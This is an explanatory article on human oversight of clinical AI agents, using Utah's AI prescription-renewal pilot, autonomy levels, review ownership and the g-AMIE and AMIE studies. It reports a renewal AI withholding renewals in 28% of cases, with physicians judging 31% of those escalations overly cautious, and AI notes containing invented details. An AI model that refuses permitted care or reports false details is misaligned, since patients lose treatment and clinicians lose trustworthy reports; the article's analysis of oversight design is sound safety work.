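# Human review of clinical AI agents: who owns each review step, when cases are escalated, and what evidence is needed before release

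## What is a human review point in a clinical AI workflow?

A human review point is a defined step in a clinical workflow where a person examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system's work and can approve, change, reject or stop it. Medicine already has many such steps for human work. A pharmacist checks a doctor's prescription before handing over the tablets, and a senior radiologist reads a trainee's report before it goes out. AI systems need them too, now that some carry out parts of care themselves instead of only giving advice, as earlier ones did.

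A clinical AI agent carries out several steps of a care task and uses tools such as the patient record or a link to a pharmacy. By contrast, a risk score, such as the chance of a stroke within ten years, or a chatbot's answer affects care only when somebody acts on it. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, give the example of an agent that optimizes a patient's blood thinners. It would look up guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring plan. The people who build and install such an agent decide whether it stops at a recommendation or also places the order, and whether a person reviews its work. Ardic (2026) treats human oversight as a safeguard that deployers add, since agents do not come with it, and finds relatively few prospective studies of agents in routine care.

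Some agents are nevertheless in use. In January 2026, Utah launched a program that lets an AI take part legally in prescription renewal decisions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes it as the first such state-approved program in the US. The company Doctronic runs the service, which covers about 190 drugs and costs the patient $4. According to company figures in *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), the service received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. A narrower Utah agent, from the psychiatry clinic Legion Health, handles only stable patients on existing, non-controlled drugs and cannot adjust doses (Utah Department of Commerce, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*). *Utah's AI physician experiment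 expands* (Bruce, 2026) also reports pilots by Nolla and August AI. More ambitious systems are still in development. *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026) reports that a US federal health research agency chose teams in June to build an autonomous heart-care agent for authorization by the Food and Drug Administration.

### A prescription renewal in five steps

A renewal is a new authorization for a drug the patient already takes. It is a good example because it is common, looks simple, and can be compared with a real service.

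1. It matches the request to one patient and one existing prescription.
2. It reads that patient's record: diagnoses, laboratory results, other drugs.
3. It questions the patient about side effects, changes in health and how they take the drug.
4. It drafts a decision to renew, to decline, or to escalate, which means passing the case to a person.
5. It sends the order to the pharmacy and writes an entry in the record.

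Doctronic's workflow runs in nearly the same order. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients prove their identity through an outside service and photograph the old label or the bottle. The software matches the names, then checks for more recent prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that shares prescription histories. Eight groups of questions follow, including the reason for the drug, interactions, allergies and whether the patient has had the right blood tests. At step 2, the real system may well have less patient information than the one in the example. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no evidence in the public materials that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. In May, the state was still considering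 whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

Each step can fail in its own way. For example, a woman might ask for another 90 days of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the Utah list. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, sometimes enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The rise often causes no symptoms, so doctors check for it with a blood test.

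At step 1 the agent may open the record of another patient with the same name, or an old duplicate of the right patient's record. Human staff make this mistake too, and Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) studied how patient photographs in the electronic record relate to orders entered for the wrong patient. At step 2 the agent may have the right record, but the potassium result may be missing from it, perhaps because another clinic ran the test. An instruction to escalate any high potassium result is then never triggered. As the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Step 3 depends on what the patient remembers and thinks worth mentioning. She may leave out the salt substitute she bought last month, which contains potassium, and the agent cannot take her blood pressure through chat.

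Step 4 can go wrong in two ways even when the facts are right. If the agent renews a drug that somebody should have reconsidered, the patient may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years, as the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned. If it declines or escalates unnecessarily, the patient may run out of tablets while waiting. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI withheld renewal in 28% of cases in the first five months, and that physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

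At step 5, a sound decision can still have no effect or reach the wrong people. Dinc and Ardic count a task as failed if an agent diagnoses correctly but does not inform the relevant clinician. Doctronic sends its data to Surescripts, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the doctor who wrote the original prescription gets no alert and may never know of the renewal.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, note that a minor error early in an agent's sequence of steps can cascade into high-impact actions. Suppose that at step 1 the agent opens the old duplicate record, where the last potassium result is normal. Step 2 then yields a normal result, and step 3 includes no extra questions about the patient's kidneys. The draft at step 4 reads "renew, potassium normal". At step 5 the agent sends the order and records that it has checked the laboratory results,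 and in three months the next renewal starts from that entry. A physician who reads the draft at step 4 will find it consistent, because all of it comes from the same wrong record. To catch the mistake, she would have to open the patient's record herself, or somebody would have to check the match at step 1. A late review point therefore cannot reliably make up for a missing early one.

### The working terms

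A review point could follow any of the five steps. At step 4, the reviewer might approve the draft, cut 90 days to 30, reject the renewal, or halt the agent because three drafts in a row looked odd. A software block is not a review point, because no person examines anything. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions such blocks for controlled substances, called hard stops, and they may be a good safeguard.

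The owner of a review point is the named person or role that must carry out the review and has the authority to act on the findings. A duty physician owns step 4 if the rota assigns her to it and if an order she rejects does not go to the pharmacy. A review point has no owner if its cases go to a shared inbox that six people check when they have time.

A slice is a narrow part of the workflow, from input to effect on care, that a team tests and releases as one unit. One slice would be renewals of lisinopril at an unchanged dose, from the patient's request to the order's arrival at the pharmacy. "Drafting decisions" for all 190 drugs is too wide to be a slice, and it ends before anything reaches a patient.

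Acceptance evidence means the results that a team must show, against limits set in advance, before it releases a slice. For the first phase, the Utah agreement names measures such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI and the share of orders that reach the pharmacy, but it sets no pass mark for them, and the phase ends after a fixed number of patients. A limit set in advance could require the phase to continue until no more than 1 renewal in 500 is wrong.

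An escalation condition is a written rule that sets when the agent must stop and pass a case to a person, which person receives it, and how fast. A missed escalation is a case that should have gone to a person but did not. One of Utah's rules lacks only a time limit. It sends a case to a provider with a Utah license if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Another rule in the same agreement applies when clinical complexity "exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", but nobody can tell whether the agent has followed it until somebody writes those thresholds down.

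### Review before, review after, and review of a sample

Prior review is review that a person must finish before the agent's output takes effect. Later review happens afterward and can cover every case or only a sample. The Utah agreement uses all three approaches in turn. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision retrospectively. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases are analyzed quarterly.

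Only prior review can stop a wrong order before it reaches the pharmacy. It also causes delay and takes up clinicians' time, both of which the agent was meant to reduce. Prior review has found problems in the Utah pilot, where Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

Retrospective review of every case can still help the patient whose case is reviewed if it happens soon enough. A physician who finds the lisinopril mistake on day 3 can phone the patient and arrange a blood test, but finding it on day 80 of a 90-day supply mostly helps later patients. The Utah clause on retrospective review sets no deadline, and for a slow-acting harm the deadline may matter more than the share of cases reviewed.

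Reviewing a sample lets a clinic estimate how often the agent goes wrong, but it will miss most individual errors. If the agent issues 1,000 renewals a month and five are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random 5% will see none of the five in about 77% of months, and one who checks 10% will see none in about 59%. It therefore matters whether a service has promised to review every case or only a sample. The agreement requires later review of every decision in the second phase, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase. For 1,000 renewals, a 10% sample means 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

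Accounts also differ on what the first 250 are. The agreement counts patients, Drug Topics (2026) counts requests, and Nonalgorithmic counts requests within each group of medicines. If all the drugs share one count, common drugs could use up the 250 before a physician has seen one renewal of sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that needs blood tests for safe use. Counting by group comes closer to releasing the work one part at a time.

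### Why "a human in the loop" says too little

Developers and officials often describe such arrangements as having a human in the loop. Seven months into the Utah pilot, Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that it had "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". That description may be fair, but a patient could not tell from it how much the doctors protected her.

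The term "human review point" doesn't specify who the human is. In the Utah program, the reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians rather than the patient's doctor. A five-member board of AI specialists oversees the program, and Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of them is a doctor.

It leaves out what the reviewer sees. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. The company's higher figure, 97%, counts the cases in which either a first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate, based on the information the AI had gathered. If the agent never fetched a potassium result, neither physician would see it, so their agreement is weak evidence about errors at step 2.

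Reviewers may also have too little time. A physician who reviews 120 drafts an hour has 30 seconds for each, which is enough to notice a strange dose but hardly enough to open the patient's record. Hurrying also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The phrase also leaves unclear what the reviewer can stop. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the licensing board that, in the pilot's first phase, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, so the physician can stop it. A physician who reviewed the same renewal a week later could object, but the patient would already have the tablets. The board called for the immediate suspension of the whole program, but the pilot continued.

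### An owner, a trigger and a test

A review point needs an owner, a trigger, and a test. The trigger determines which cases the owner reviews, which may be all cases, a random sample, or those that meet an escalation condition. The test is a way to check whether the review works.

A records clerk might own the review of the match at step 1, and the trigger might be any request for which two records share a name and date of birth. The clinic could test this review point by feeding in requests with known duplicates and counting how many reach the clerk and how many of those the clerk resolves correctly. The duty physician might own the review of the draft at step 4, and the trigger might be a missing or high potassium result in a patient on lisinopril.

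The test is the easiest of the three to leave out, because a service that records its reviewers' decisions seems to have one already. Utah's main measure in the first phase is how often physicians agree with the AI. A good agent would produce a high rate of agreement, but so would a tired reviewer who approves everything. To tell these cases apart, someone has to give the physician drafts with known errors and count how many she stops.

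## Which steps need a person's approval before anything happens?

Most clinics will want a person to approve some of the five steps in a prescription renewal, but not all of them. If staff had to confirm the match, the record, the questions, the draft and the order, a physician could probably have renewed the drug herself in less time. With no approval at all, the clinic would learn of errors only after patients have the tablets. Clinics have little guidance on which steps to review. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as systems gain autonomy.

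### Four criteria for placing a review point

A clinic can judge each step by how badly an error could hurt the patient, how soon someone would notice the error, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether the action reaches a system outside the institution.

How much harm an error can do depends on the particular output as well as the kind of task. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, give the example of bowel biopsies, where findings range from minor changes that need no treatment to cancer. Likewise, mistakenly renewing a hay fever tablet usually does little harm, while mistakenly renewing sacubitril-valsartan can do a lot. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a procedure in which an institution splits the workflow into tasks and assigns each one a starting tier of review. The institution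 then raises the level of review if an error could cause severe or irreversible harm, if time is short, if the output is uncertain or conflicts with other evidence, or if equity is a concern. One tier is for tasks that physicians may not delegate at all.

Whether a clinic can undo an action often depends on how far it has gone. A clinic can delete a draft order without consequence. It can usually cancel an order for lisinopril within the first hour, but after the patient has taken the tablets for six weeks, it can only treat the effects. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore recommends placing human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions, because a nominal check at the end achieves less. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, use the broader idea of recoverability, which covers whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and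 reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences stay limited. Writing about machines that physically handle patients, they argue that competence is necessary but not enough, because the remaining failures may be unrecoverable. The same reasoning applies to prescriptions, so an agent that errs once in 10,000 cases may still need a person's approval to prescribe a drug that can kill with one wrong dose.

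*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter for hospital leaders, judges safety by how long an action could go undiscovered. A pharmacist would probably notice a tenfold dose of lisinopril the same day, but a rise in potassium might go unnoticed until the next blood test, which could be months away. The chapter accepts review after the action only if staff can readily reverse the actions, there are too many to review one by one, and monitoring reliably picks out the unusual ones before they cause harm. A silent rise in potassium doesn't meet the last condition unless someone orders the blood test.

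An action that leaves the institution is harder to correct, because a hospital can edit its own records but can only ask a pharmacy or an insurer to edit theirs. The chapter's example is an agent that submits prior authorization requests, which ask an insurer to agree to pay for a treatment. If the agent makes a mistake, the error is in the insurer's system before anyone at the hospital looks. The chapter still makes human review optional for low-risk requests of this kind, while it requires approval of every change to a patient's medication list, which stays inside the hospital. That ordering is defensible because a wrong medication list can lead the next doctor to prescribe a dangerous combination, whereas a wrong insurance request more often causes delay and paperwork. The fact that an action leaves the institution is a reason to review it earlier, but the severity of a possible error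 probably matters more.

### A scale for tasks and actions

Researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for clinical systems since at least 2021, when Festor, Habli, Jia and colleagues published *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*. The most useful recent version comes from Liu and Liu (2026), who wrote about recoverability. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, their viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), describes five levels, from A0 to A4.

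The lisinopril renewal illustrates all five levels. At A0, informational support, the software shows the physician the latest potassium result. At A1, advisory decision support, it recommends renewal and she writes the order. At A2, human-confirmed execution, it prepares the order and she releases it. At A3, bounded delegated action, it sends the order without anyone approving it first, within limits people set. At A4, adaptive autonomous management, it might manage the patient's blood pressure treatment for months, changing the dose as readings come in.

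The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorizes it for this particular case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the system influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach, and whether it can change its own scope. These details describe the system more fully but do not affect its level.

The scale classifies a task and action together, within a clinic's workflow, rather than a product, because one product can work at several levels. In the Utah pilot, the same software moves from A2 to A3 when physicians switch from reviewing beforehand to reviewing afterward. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that a highly capable system may hold little authority if a clinician must approve everything before execution. A hospital committee using the scale would therefore approve specific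 pairs of tasks and actions, and could accept "draft a lisinopril renewal" while refusing "send a lisinopril renewal".

At A1, nothing happens if the physician ignores the software's advice, and she might notice a wrong dose as she types it. At A2, the software prepares actions that are ready to execute, such as a complete order that she can send with one click. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed and case-specific authorization before release. Approving forty renewals at once would not be case-specific, and a screen that showed "potassium normal" without the date or source of the result would arguably leave the physician uninformed.

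People approve each case at A2, but at A3 they approve a rule, such as "renew lisinopril at the same dose for adults with a normal potassium result in the past six months". The physician who approves that rule has to anticipate every patient it will cover, including those with a duplicate record, without seeing any of them.

Utah's draft legislation of November 2026 makes nearly the same distinction. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that under the draft, an "assistive" system must wait for a licensed provider's decision before any clinical action, while a "directive" system follows a pre-approved written protocol and acts before a provider has looked at the case. The draft calls a system "integrated autonomous" if it can diagnose, treat or prescribe and no provider meaningfully reviews the result. A review is meaningful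 only if a provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it.

### The renewal example on the scale

The table places each step of the renewal on the scale and uses the four criteria to suggest where a cautious clinic might require prior review.

| Step | Action | Level | Prior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Match | Attach the request to a patient's record | A3, or A2 if a clerk confirms | For ambiguous matches |
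| 2. Read | Show diagnoses, results and other drugs | A0 | None |
| 3. Question | Put a fixed set of questions to the patient | A3 | None for the questions, but required for any advice |
| 4. Draft | Recommend a decision, or prepare an order | A1 for a recommendation, A2 for an order | A physician decides |
| 5. Send | Transmit the order and update the record | A2 with a physician's release, A3 without | Every order, until evidence supports delegation |

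The match at step 1 may run at A3 in many systems, because the agent picks a record and carries on. A wrong match stays inside the clinic, takes a minute to fix and harms nobody by itself, but later reviewers are unlikely to catch it. A clerk should therefore settle any ambiguous match before the agent reads the record.

If the agent declines a renewal at step 4 and nobody reviews the refusal, it has acted at A3, and a patient with heart failure may run out of tablets. A clinic that reviews only approvals would miss these refusals. Passing the case to a person is safer, provided they respond in time.

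People may disagree about some of these placements. For example, a clinic could argue that asking questions is not a clinical action and belongs at A0. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether different assessors assign the same level. They also stress that a level describes who holds authority, not whether the arrangement is safe. They treat greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level permanently.

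### Letting the AI act alone on some cases

Jia and colleagues propose dividing pathology cases so that the AI handles some alone, the clinician handles others alone, and the clinician decides the rest with the AI's prediction in view. They base this on the tendency of people and AI systems to make different errors. They also point out that there is little evidence that AI advice improves clinicians' overall performance, that such advice can make a clinician fixate on the wrong diagnosis, and that checking every output adds to the workload.

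Six factors determine the route: the type of task, the clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence, the AI's known weaknesses, and known human weaknesses. The paper applies these factors to COBIx, a tool that examines images of bowel biopsies. Bowel biopsies make up about 10% of tissue samples sent to laboratories, and 30–40% of these biopsies are normal.

COBIx would first exclude blurred or folded slides, samples with too little tissue and samples from other parts of the gut. It would then label each remaining slide as normal or as one of four types of abnormality, with a confidence score. A pathologist would see every slide with a low score, and every abnormal slide whatever its score, because missing a cancer is the worst error the tool could make. If a slide was labelled normal with a high score, the system would check what the endoscopist saw inside the bowel.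 If that examination was also normal, the AI could issue the report alone; otherwise, the case would go to a pathologist. Cases from patients with a transplant history would also go to a pathologist, since these patients can have a rare condition that COBIx has not learned to detect.

The comparison with the endoscopy is probably the strongest part of the design, because it relies on evidence the AI did not produce. A confidence score is weaker protection. In a well-calibrated system, a score of 0.9 means the system is right 90% of the time, so about 30 of 300 reports issued at exactly that score would be wrong. Neural networks also tend to be overconfident, as the authors acknowledge.

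Direct evidence for the approach is still limited. Jia and colleagues cite a retrospective study of breast screening in which a similar division of cases raised sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 2.6% and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) by 1.0%, compared with radiologists working unaided. They propose a workflow for COBIx but report no results from its use. They also warn that normal slides are the quickest to read, so removing a third of the slides would save much less than a third of the work. Trainees would lose the easy cases on which they learn what normal looks like, and might later overdiagnose.

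The argument applies less well to a renewal agent than to a slide reader. Jia and colleagues consider image analysis and laboratory work more suitable than tasks that depend heavily on context, and a renewal depends on what the patient says and what other clinics have done. A clinic could still copy the endoscopy check by letting the agent renew lisinopril without a person's approval only if the potassium result in the record agreed with one sent directly by the laboratory and matched to the patient by a separate identifier.

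### The case for reviewing every clinical output

Other sources reject this kind of delegation. iatroX's *Read the Chart, Recommend the Action, Write It Back*, published by a vendor of clinical AI, opposes letting agents take any action with real clinical consequences without an explicit human decision point. NHIMG's *What do healthcare organisations get wrong about clinical AI autonomy?* allows more freedom for administrative tasks but calls for a physician to review clinical outputs before they become final. The best reason for this view is that an agent cannot tell which facts it is missing. A confident "renew" looks the same whether the agent used the right patient's record or the wrong one, but a physician who knows the patient might notice the error.

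Whether a step is administrative or clinical is not a very reliable guide to its risk, though. Matching a request to a record is administrative, but a mistake can lead to a patient getting someone else's drug. Universal review also makes patients wait longer for routine prescriptions and spreads physicians' attention over many cases that don't need it. Resolving the disagreement depends largely on knowing how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch most of them, the delay may be worth it, but if they approve nearly everything, universal review adds little. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* that the American Medical Association has taken a conditional position.

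*From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article, proposes an "AI Resident" to save clinicians the time and attention they lose to fragmented software and repetitive digital work, while still requiring their approval. The agent would work rather like a junior doctor who prepares a case for a senior one. It would follow a protocol to assemble low-risk packages of work, link each item to its source, and hand the packages to a clinician for review. At high-risk transitions, the software would deliberately slow the clinician down, which Zhai and colleagues call "cognitive friction".

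For the lisinopril renewal, a package could contain the request, the last three potassium results with their dates and laboratories, the pharmacy history and a draft order. The friction might be that the physician has to enter the date of the latest potassium result before she can sign. This would keep the agent at A1 or A2. The approach helps only if physicians can check a package faster than they could prepare one, and if the friction appears rarely enough that they don't learn to click through it.

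### Physician approval after an AI interview

A Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), offers some evidence on how an A2 arrangement performs. The researchers adapted AMIE, the company's experimental system for medical interviews, into g-AMIE, which interviewed patients by text chat but had to leave all "individualized medical advice" to a physician. They defined this as a diagnosis specific to the patient, or a recommendation of treatment, medication, lifestyle changes, tests or referrals suited to that patient. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities. A second AI component checked each reply for advice and could revise it up to three times before the patient saw it.

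g-AMIE could interview the patient without a physician present. It then wrote a clinical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reviewed both alongside the full transcript, edited them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The patient received no diagnosis until a physician had approved it.

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had about five years of experience or less, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians were not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

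| Share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individualized advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Favorable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

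Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. Across all groups, reviewers found clinically significant reasons to edit about 40% of the sections, most often the treatment plan. They added tests and safety advice, moved patients to a higher level of care, removed invented details and shortened g-AMIE's long notes. g-AMIE's notes and the clinicians' notes contained invented or misremembered details at broadly similar rates, and the researchers judged qualitatively that reviewers consistently corrected them.

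The reviewers' edits did not reliably improve the diagnosis. For g-AMIE, they improved it in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. Independent raters also judged that the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including a lack of training for the task and disagreement among physicians about what a good note contains. The result weakens the assumption that a physician's approval automatically raises quality. The approval step let reviewers stop bad messages, which is valuable when errors are severe, but it also let them make good messages worse.

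The comparison between the AI and the clinicians deserves caution. Primary care physicians do not normally withhold their opinion during a consultation, and none of the clinicians had trained for this format. The patients were actors, and all the authors worked for Google's parent company, which funded the study. The ban on giving advice was also hard to define. Three raters labeled 1,309 turns of earlier AI conversations and agreed on 80% of them. A clinic that bars its renewal agent from giving advice will have the same difficulty with sentences like "keep taking your tablets until you hear from us".

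### A follow-up with real patients

Google and a Boston hospital have since tried AMIE with real patients, under a different form of review. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited adults with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic, and 100 of them completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. The study was later published in *The Lancet*, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

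This version of AMIE did tell patients about possible diagnoses, in tentative terms, before their own clinician had seen them. A physician supervised each chat live on a shared screen and had to stop it if there was immediate concern that someone could be harmed, if the AI significantly distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Right after each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. Under the four criteria, the researchers accepted that information would reach the patient without prior approval and cut the time it took to discover errors to minutes.

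No supervisor had to stop a chat. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors added or corrected something three times, including a surgery date that AMIE had placed in the future. The count may be higher in the published version, since Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts it at as many as six. The absence of stops is some evidence of conversational safety, which is how Google Research presents it, but zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would mean a stop every few days in a busy clinic. The study also excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies, yet two participants turned out during the chat to have one of these concerns, because the reason for the visit in their chart was not what they wanted to discuss. A renewal agent that relies on a label in the record to exclude risky cases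 would have the same weakness.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, and its top suggestion was right for 55. Patients never saw AMIE's management plans, but raters who did not know who or what had written each plan found them about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, though less practical and less cost-effective.

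Live supervision of this kind requires one physician for every conversation, so it suits a trial better than a routine service. The later check by the patient's own clinician took less physician time but was less dependable. The clinic sent the clinician the transcript and a summary before each visit, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported having had no chance to read either. The visits went ahead anyway because the workflow didn't require clinicians to read them first. A prescription order at A2, however, is held until the physician approves it, even if the physician is busy.

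## Who should own each review step?

A clinic that requires a physician to approve every order before it goes through still has to decide which physician will do it, who will replace her when she is away, and who will check whether she has started to approve everything. Human oversight includes all of these responsibilities, but a policy that assigns it to "the clinician" usually specifies only who signs off on orders.

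### Six jobs

| Job | Example from a renewal service | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Review the single case | Approve, change or reject one lisinopril draft | Treating clinician, pharmacist or nurse |
| Receive escalations | Take over when a patient reports fainting | Duty clinician |
| Set the thresholds | Decide which potassium result sends a case to a person | Senior physician or pharmacist for that group of drugs |
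| Approve release | Allow the agent to start on lisinopril | Governance committee |
| Watch performance | Notice that rejected drafts have doubled in a month | Clinical safety officer, with data from the developer |
| Stop the service | Switch the agent off when laboratory results stop arriving | Anyone on duty for a pause, the medical director for longer |

One person can often both review drafts and handle escalations. A physician can read drafts in a quiet hour, but an escalation can arrive at any time, for example when a patient mentions fainting, so its owner has to be reachable and free to drop other work.

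Setting a threshold takes both technical and clinical knowledge. The developer may know how often the agent misreads a laboratory result, while a pharmacist knows what high potassium can do to a patient on lisinopril. The clinician should make the decision because it trades one kind of harm to patients against another.

A governance committee includes people who never see a draft. The committee at UMass Memorial Health, a Massachusetts hospital group, includes clinicians, IT staff, lawyers, risk managers, ethicists and health equity staff, according to Cheney in HealthLeaders. The clinical safety officer, an established role in the English health service, is a clinician responsible for the safety of an organization's software.

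Research offers little help in choosing how to divide these jobs. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, distinguishes between carrying out a task, having authority over a care decision, and accountability, which includes investigating incidents, notifying the people affected and providing a remedy. Some of the reports it covers describe who had decision authority in live services, but none evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error. The case for any division therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and workload.

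### Jobs to keep apart

A physician who reviews drafts should not be the only judge of how well the review works. If she approves a wrong dose because she believes it is right, she will probably count it as correct when she later audits her own decisions. The Utah pilot has a similar problem, because its main measure of the AI comes from the company's own reviewers.

The person who receives escalations should not be the only one who sets the threshold for them. If the agent wakes a physician twice a night over slightly raised potassium, she has a reason to raise the threshold. She may also be right that the calls are unnecessary, so whoever sets the threshold should consult her and review both the unnecessary calls and the cases the agent failed to escalate.

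Developers know the most about their agent, but they earn money when a clinic releases it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a division of responsibilities that addresses this conflict of interest. Developers define the intended use, document the limitations and validate updates. Healthcare organizations buy the system, evaluate it locally, train staff, monitor it and respond to incidents. Clinicians interpret the output for each patient. The clinic therefore decides whether the developer's evidence is good enough.

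Approving release and stopping the service are also poorly suited to the same owner. A committee that has approved an agent may be slow to admit a mistake, and one that meets monthly will be slow to act regardless. A nurse or physician on duty should be able to pause the agent without asking permission, because an unnecessary pause only means a morning of manual renewals. Restarting can take longer, and someone should have to find out what went wrong first.

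A practice with two doctors cannot assign six jobs to six different people. One doctor can both review drafts and take escalations, and the practice can trade audits with a neighboring practice, so that each practice's pharmacist checks 20 of the other's cases a month. If the practice can separate only one pair of jobs, it should probably separate reviewing cases from judging the reviews, because if one person does both, an error can continue for months without anyone noticing.

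### An example from radiology

The most detailed general account of how these jobs fit together is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by 20 researchers in fields including computer science, psychology and law. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. By this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, regardless of how many cases people review.

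The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who oversee the task layer, with their own tools and rules. In the paper's example, an AI tool checks head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability. In the task layer, radiologists or emergency clinicians review the flags, read the images and make quick decisions about treatment. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift (changes in the AI's performance over time). Their software records diagnoses for audit and flags possible misdiagnoses. The organization has to give them time to review and provide a way for front-line and senior radiologists to reach each other.

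Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three parts. Real-time oversight can stop or correct a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight involves reviewing many cases and leads to changes in the AI, the task or the organization. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for example when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to insist on retraining.

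The ordinary reviewer's role is less clear. Radiologists who review the AI's flags are in the task layer, yet the paper's example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Similarly, the duty physician who approves drafts in a renewal service could count as the agent's user or its overseer. Counting her as a user is safer, because otherwise the clinic may conclude that oversight is complete once she has signed, and nobody will check whether she and the agent reach good decisions together. In Google's g-AMIE study, independent raters were needed to show that the reviewers' edits worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it.

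The paper also separates three goals for overseers, from easiest to hardest: taking over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A clinic should tell each owner which goal applies. The clinician who takes escalations mainly has to be available and understand the case quickly. The physician who reviews drafts has to detect errors, so she needs information from outside the draft.

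### The American Medical Association's framework

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, released a governance framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. Its principle, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, is that such agents must have evidence behind them and must keep performing well. Four questions then guide the AMA's approach. They deal with which tasks an AI tool may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce adds that the questions bear on liability and licensure. A second AMA framework followed at the end of the month, on how different parties should share responsibility for decisions and failures, as reported by Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

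Permission and accountability appear in the same short list, which is useful for a clinic. It could cover both in one sentence: the agent may prepare renewals of lisinopril at an unchanged dose, for adults with a potassium result from the past six months, and the medical director answers for it. If the clinic later adds sacubitril-valsartan, it has to write a new sentence, and a cardiologist may be the better person to name. The agent must also keep performing well, so somebody has to keep measuring its performance. A clinic that names an accountable person at launch but then stops measuring has met only part of the principle.

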